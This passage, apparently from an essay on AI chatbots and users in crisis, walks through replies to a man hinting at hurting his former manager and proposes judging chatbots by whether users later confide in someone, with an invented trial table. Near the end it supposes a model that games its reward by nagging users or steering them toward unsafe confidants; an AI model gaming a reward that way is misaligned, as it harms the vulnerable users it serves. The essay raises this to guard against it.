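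A better reply might be: "Losing your job and then seeing it go to his friend would make a lot of people furious. When you say he'll wish he'd kept quiet, are you thinking about hurting him?" This acknowledges Daniel's anger without agreeing that the manager deserves to suffer. The Model Spec tells the assistant never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse a request, but Daniel hasn't made a request, and the question is meant to find out how much trouble he is in.

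If Daniel says he is planning to take the manager to an employment tribunal, the chatbot can help him with that, and the question was only a minor inconvenience. If he says instead that most nights he thinks about hurting the manager but probably wouldn't do it, the chatbot could ask whether he has a weapon or has thought about when he would do it, and whether anyone else knows. Daniel might answer that he could tell his sister, but she has enough to deal with.

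He has now named someone he could tell and explained why he hasn't told her. The chatbot could say that she would probably rather hear it tonight than find out later, and offer him a draft message he can edit: "I'm not OK. I keep thinking about hurting my old manager and it's scaring me. Can you come round?"

The middle sentence of that message matters most. If Daniel wrote only that he was having a hard time, his sister might come round, cook him dinner and leave without learning that the manager was in danger. If he had mentioned a gun, the chatbot could also suggest that he ask her to take it home with her.

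If he said he was about to drive to the warehouse, there would be no time for drafting. The chatbot should urge him to stay where he is and call emergency services, and the provider would have grounds to contact the police. If he said nothing like that, the chatbot could ask the next day whether he had spoken to her.

### Scoring what users do afterwards

Companies commonly train chatbots by scoring sample replies and adjusting the model to produce more like those that score well. If every reply with a hotline number scores well, the model will learn to give the number. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, 99.8 per cent of first referrals named a specific resource, so scoring replies this way can no longer distinguish good chatbots from poor ones.

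A better measure would be whether the user later told someone. When consenting users disclose distress or anger, a company could randomly assign them to one of two versions of a chatbot. A week later, the company would ask whether they had told a person what they told the chatbot, whom they told and what happened.

The wording of the question matters, because a user can be in contact with people without confiding in them. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which 48 per cent of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or doctor. A user who says he saw his therapist may not have told the therapist what he told the chatbot.

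The company would also have to follow up users who stopped using the chatbot. In this invented trial, each version has 1,000 users:

| | Version A: gives a hotline number every time | Version B: asks who could help and drafts a message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a hotline number | 100% | 70% |
| Users who answer the follow-up | 500 | 800 |
| Users who say they told someone | 150 | 200 |
| Share of those who answered | 30% | 25% |
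| Share of all 1,000 | 15% | 20% |

Version A looks better on hotline numbers and among the users who answered, but Version B looks better if those who didn't answer had told nobody. Many of them may have left because they disliked the chatbot, so the company would need to email or telephone them to find out.

Such a trial would need about 1,100 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent in the share who tell someone. A trial of that size would almost certainly include nobody planning a mass shooting. Researchers would have to assume that whatever helps an angry or despairing person to tell someone also helps a person who is thinking about murder. That assumption could be wrong, because a person thinking about murder may keep quiet for fear of arrest.

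A company could use the trial's results to learn which features of a reply lead people to tell someone, though the results would come too late and from too few people to score every reply in training. It might find that asking people what stops them from telling someone helps, but that repeating a phone number does not. It could then reward the features that helped when it trains a new model, and repeat the trial to check whether that model leads more people to tell someone.

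If companies rewarded a model only for getting users to talk to someone, it might learn to nag them or steer them towards whoever was easiest to reach. A teenager who took its advice, told a violent father and was beaten would count as a success. Companies should therefore also ask in the follow-up whether the person listened, whether the user was glad to have spoken and whether anyone got hurt, and lower the score if any answer is bad.
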